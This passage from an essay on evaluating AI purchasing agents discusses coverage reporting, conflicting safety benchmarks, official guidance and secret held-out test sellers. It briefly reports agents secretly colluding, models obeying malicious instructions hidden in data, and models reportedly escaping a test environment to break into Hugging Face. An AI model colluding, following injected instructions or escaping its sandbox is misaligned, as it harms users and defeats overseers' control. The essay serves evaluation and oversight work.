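Evaluations with several language-model agents have mostly tested for failures to coordinate and less often for collusion, though collusion can do serious damage. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, ColludeBench, in which secret collusion between agents cut consumer surplus from 79.3 to zero. Independent draws would almost never produce a group of colluding agents, so the purchasing agent's report lists colluding sellers among the omissions.

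A safety score can also depend heavily on which risk the evaluator chose to test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was among the safest at refusing harmful tasks, with an unsafe score of 0.04, but had the worst possible score, 1.00, for obeying malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on the first test, at 0.74, and the safest on the second, at 0.40.

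The four benchmarks' rankings had an agreement score of 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because ten of the eleven models in the calculation scored zero on one benchmark, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The reversals between the other benchmarks are still large enough that readers learn little from "passed a safety benchmark" unless they know which one.

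They propose eight items that every such benchmark should report, including the agent's level of authority, how realistic the environment is, the severity of each harm, and the variation between runs. Adding these items would improve the purchasing agent's report too, but they don't include the distribution from which the counterparts are drawn.

Several of the evaluations described earlier supply part of what a reader needs. TERMS-Bench covers the first three items well, and Anthropic disclosed Project Deal's main omission, tough competition. The Concordia Contest had no prior over goals, so its average score doesn't refer to any known population.

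OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the source and number of its simulated tasks. A company applying the results to its own suppliers would still need to know how those suppliers differ from the people and software OpenAI's staff deal with.

### Official guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks for language models and agents, and how to analyse and report the results.

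Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's recommendations to consider publishing results for individual test items and to qualify any claims, but argues that average accuracy hides too much. An agent that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably, even if both have the same average. The comment therefore asks evaluators to run each task several times and to report the worst outcomes and how much failures vary in severity. For the purchasing agent, this would mean also reporting the cost of each failure, since 25 bad contracts that lose $10 each matter less than one that loses $100,000.

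They also want evaluators to release transcripts. In their own study of 14 models, transcripts from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have revealed. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives a similar reason, using the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. If both count as successes, the score can't distinguish them. Likewise, one purchasing agent may avoid a harmful clause because it reads contracts, while another avoids it because the simulated seller happened to leave it out.

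The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they measure, acknowledge what they leave out, and test under conditions close to real use. These principles apply directly to simulated counterparts, but the document mainly concerns tests of what models can do and excludes evaluations of agents and of how models tend to behave.

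More broadly, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from network member Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version of the system, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

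The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (text available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) is more demanding. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to sign it as a way of meeting their legal obligations. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to serious risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and describe their assumptions about how people will use the model. The code lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among possible sources of such risks.

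Signatories must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the purchasing agent, five random transcripts out of 3,000 would have only a 9% chance of including a failure. Five from each kind of seller would work much better, since the five with strongly spiteful sellers alone would have a 93% chance of including one. The code partly addresses the risk of missing failures by requiring developers to add any transcripts that materially help to explain a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

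Most companies that use AI agents will not have to follow the code, since its drafters expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. But one of its rules would suit any coverage report. Developers must update their report when new information or events undermine the evidence that test results carry over to real use. The purchasing company could likewise date its report and commit to repeating the comparison with real sellers every few months, or sooner if sellers start using new tactics.

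Standards for automated driving deal more directly with unfamiliar situations. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety case is a good model for reporting coverage because each percentage has to support a particular claim. For example, 100% coverage of α could support the claim that the agent has faced every degree of spite, but not that it has faced every tactic.

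### Objections to publishing a coverage figure

A salesperson can copy "100% coverage" from even a careful report into a brochure and leave out the rest of the table. The company could make this harder by stating in the same phrase what the percentage refers to, as in "simulated sellers reached 84% of the clusters in our 2026 records". It could also list the gaps first. "We did not test colluding sellers" is hard to use in an advertisement, and it is more useful than a percentage to a customer who buys from a small group of suppliers. If the company has room for only one number, the failure rate with the worst kind of seller would mislead fewer people than a coverage percentage.

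A published measure can also become a target. The company could raise its cluster coverage from 84% to 100% by building sellers that behave like those in the eight missing clusters, which would improve the test. But it could also reach 100% without improving the test, by merging the 50 clusters into five broad ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a related pressure, in which evaluators who automate their scoring drift towards whatever a machine can score easily.

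If evaluators fix the radius, clusters and list of dimensions before the test, they can't adjust them later to suit the result. Reporting several measures also helps, because a change that inflates one may not affect another. A company could still choose a convenient list of dimensions before the test, so someone outside the company has to be able to add to it.

Developers could also train their agents on the published goals. A developer that knows only the prior can train against newly drawn sellers from the whole range, which should make the agent better at dealing with all of them. But if the developer has the 3,000 sellers themselves, the agent may learn their individual quirks, such as a phrase that always comes before a harmful clause. The evaluator can therefore publish the prior and the method for building sellers while keeping the sellers used in the final test secret. An agent trained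 on the prior will still do better in the test than it would with sellers outside the prior.

Another risk of publishing failures in detail is that a spiteful seller could learn exactly which clause the agent overlooks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as regulators, and the developer. The company could publish the failure rate with strongly spiteful sellers but show the harmful clauses only to an assessor and the engineers repairing the agent.

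Most of the nine items take almost no extra work to report, because the evaluator had to choose the prior, the radius and the number of sellers to run the test at all. Recalculating the failure rate for another mix takes minutes. Checking that the simulated sellers act on their goals and comparing them with real sellers take much more work. A small company whose agent buys stationery might reasonably skip the comparison and write "not done", but that would be much harder to justify for a company whose agent buys hospital equipment.

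### Held-out counterparts and outside assessors

An outside assessor can keep some counterparts secret and use them only for the final test. Suppose the company's agent fails with 2 of 100 strongly spiteful sellers from a published set, but with 30 of 100 secret ones that the assessor drew from the same prior. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the agent has learned to handle the published sellers but not spiteful sellers in general.

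Because both sets come from the same prior, similar results would not show how the agent handles anything outside it. The assessor could test this by holding out whole kinds of seller. For example, the published sellers might hide costs only in the delivery terms, while the secret ones hide them in the warranty. The Concordia Contest similarly evaluated agents in scenarios entrants had not seen. Failures with held-out kinds are some of the best available evidence about how the agent handles unfamiliar counterparts, although the assessor still has to think of those kinds.

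NIST has begun testing models on secret data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text, so it doesn't yet cover negotiation. PYMNTS also notes that the launch followed reports of OpenAI models escaping their test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assessor therefore has to hide the secret sellers from the agent as well as its developer, for instance by running them on machines the agent can't reach.

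The developer could also learn about the sellers by recording the test. Under the EU code, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that outside evaluators use its models with settings that stop the company from storing the content.

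Secret test material becomes less useful as results are reported, even if nobody steals it. If the assessor tells the company that its agent fails with sellers who hide costs in the warranty, the company will fix that weakness, and those sellers will become ordinary training material. Withholding the result would keep the test fresh but leave a known fault in a product that people are using. The assessor should disclose the fault and build new sellers for the next test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators have not settled how much test material to keep secret, but it thinks the proportion has to be large because developers can generate more training data from whatever they see.

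The public also has to trust an assessor whose tests it can't inspect. Before testing begins, the assessor could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret sellers, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The assessor could release the sellers after retiring them, so that anyone could check that they match the code. The assessor should also disclose who paid for the work.

Outside assessors need enough time and access to do more than repeat the company's own tests. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. For the purchasing agent, an assessor could spend that time reading transcripts from each kind of seller, checking whether the sellers designed to be spiteful acted that way, and searching the company's records for the behaviour in the eight missing clusters. If those clusters contained sellers who hide costs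 in the contract, the assessor could build such sellers and replace part of the 7% gap with a measured failure rate.
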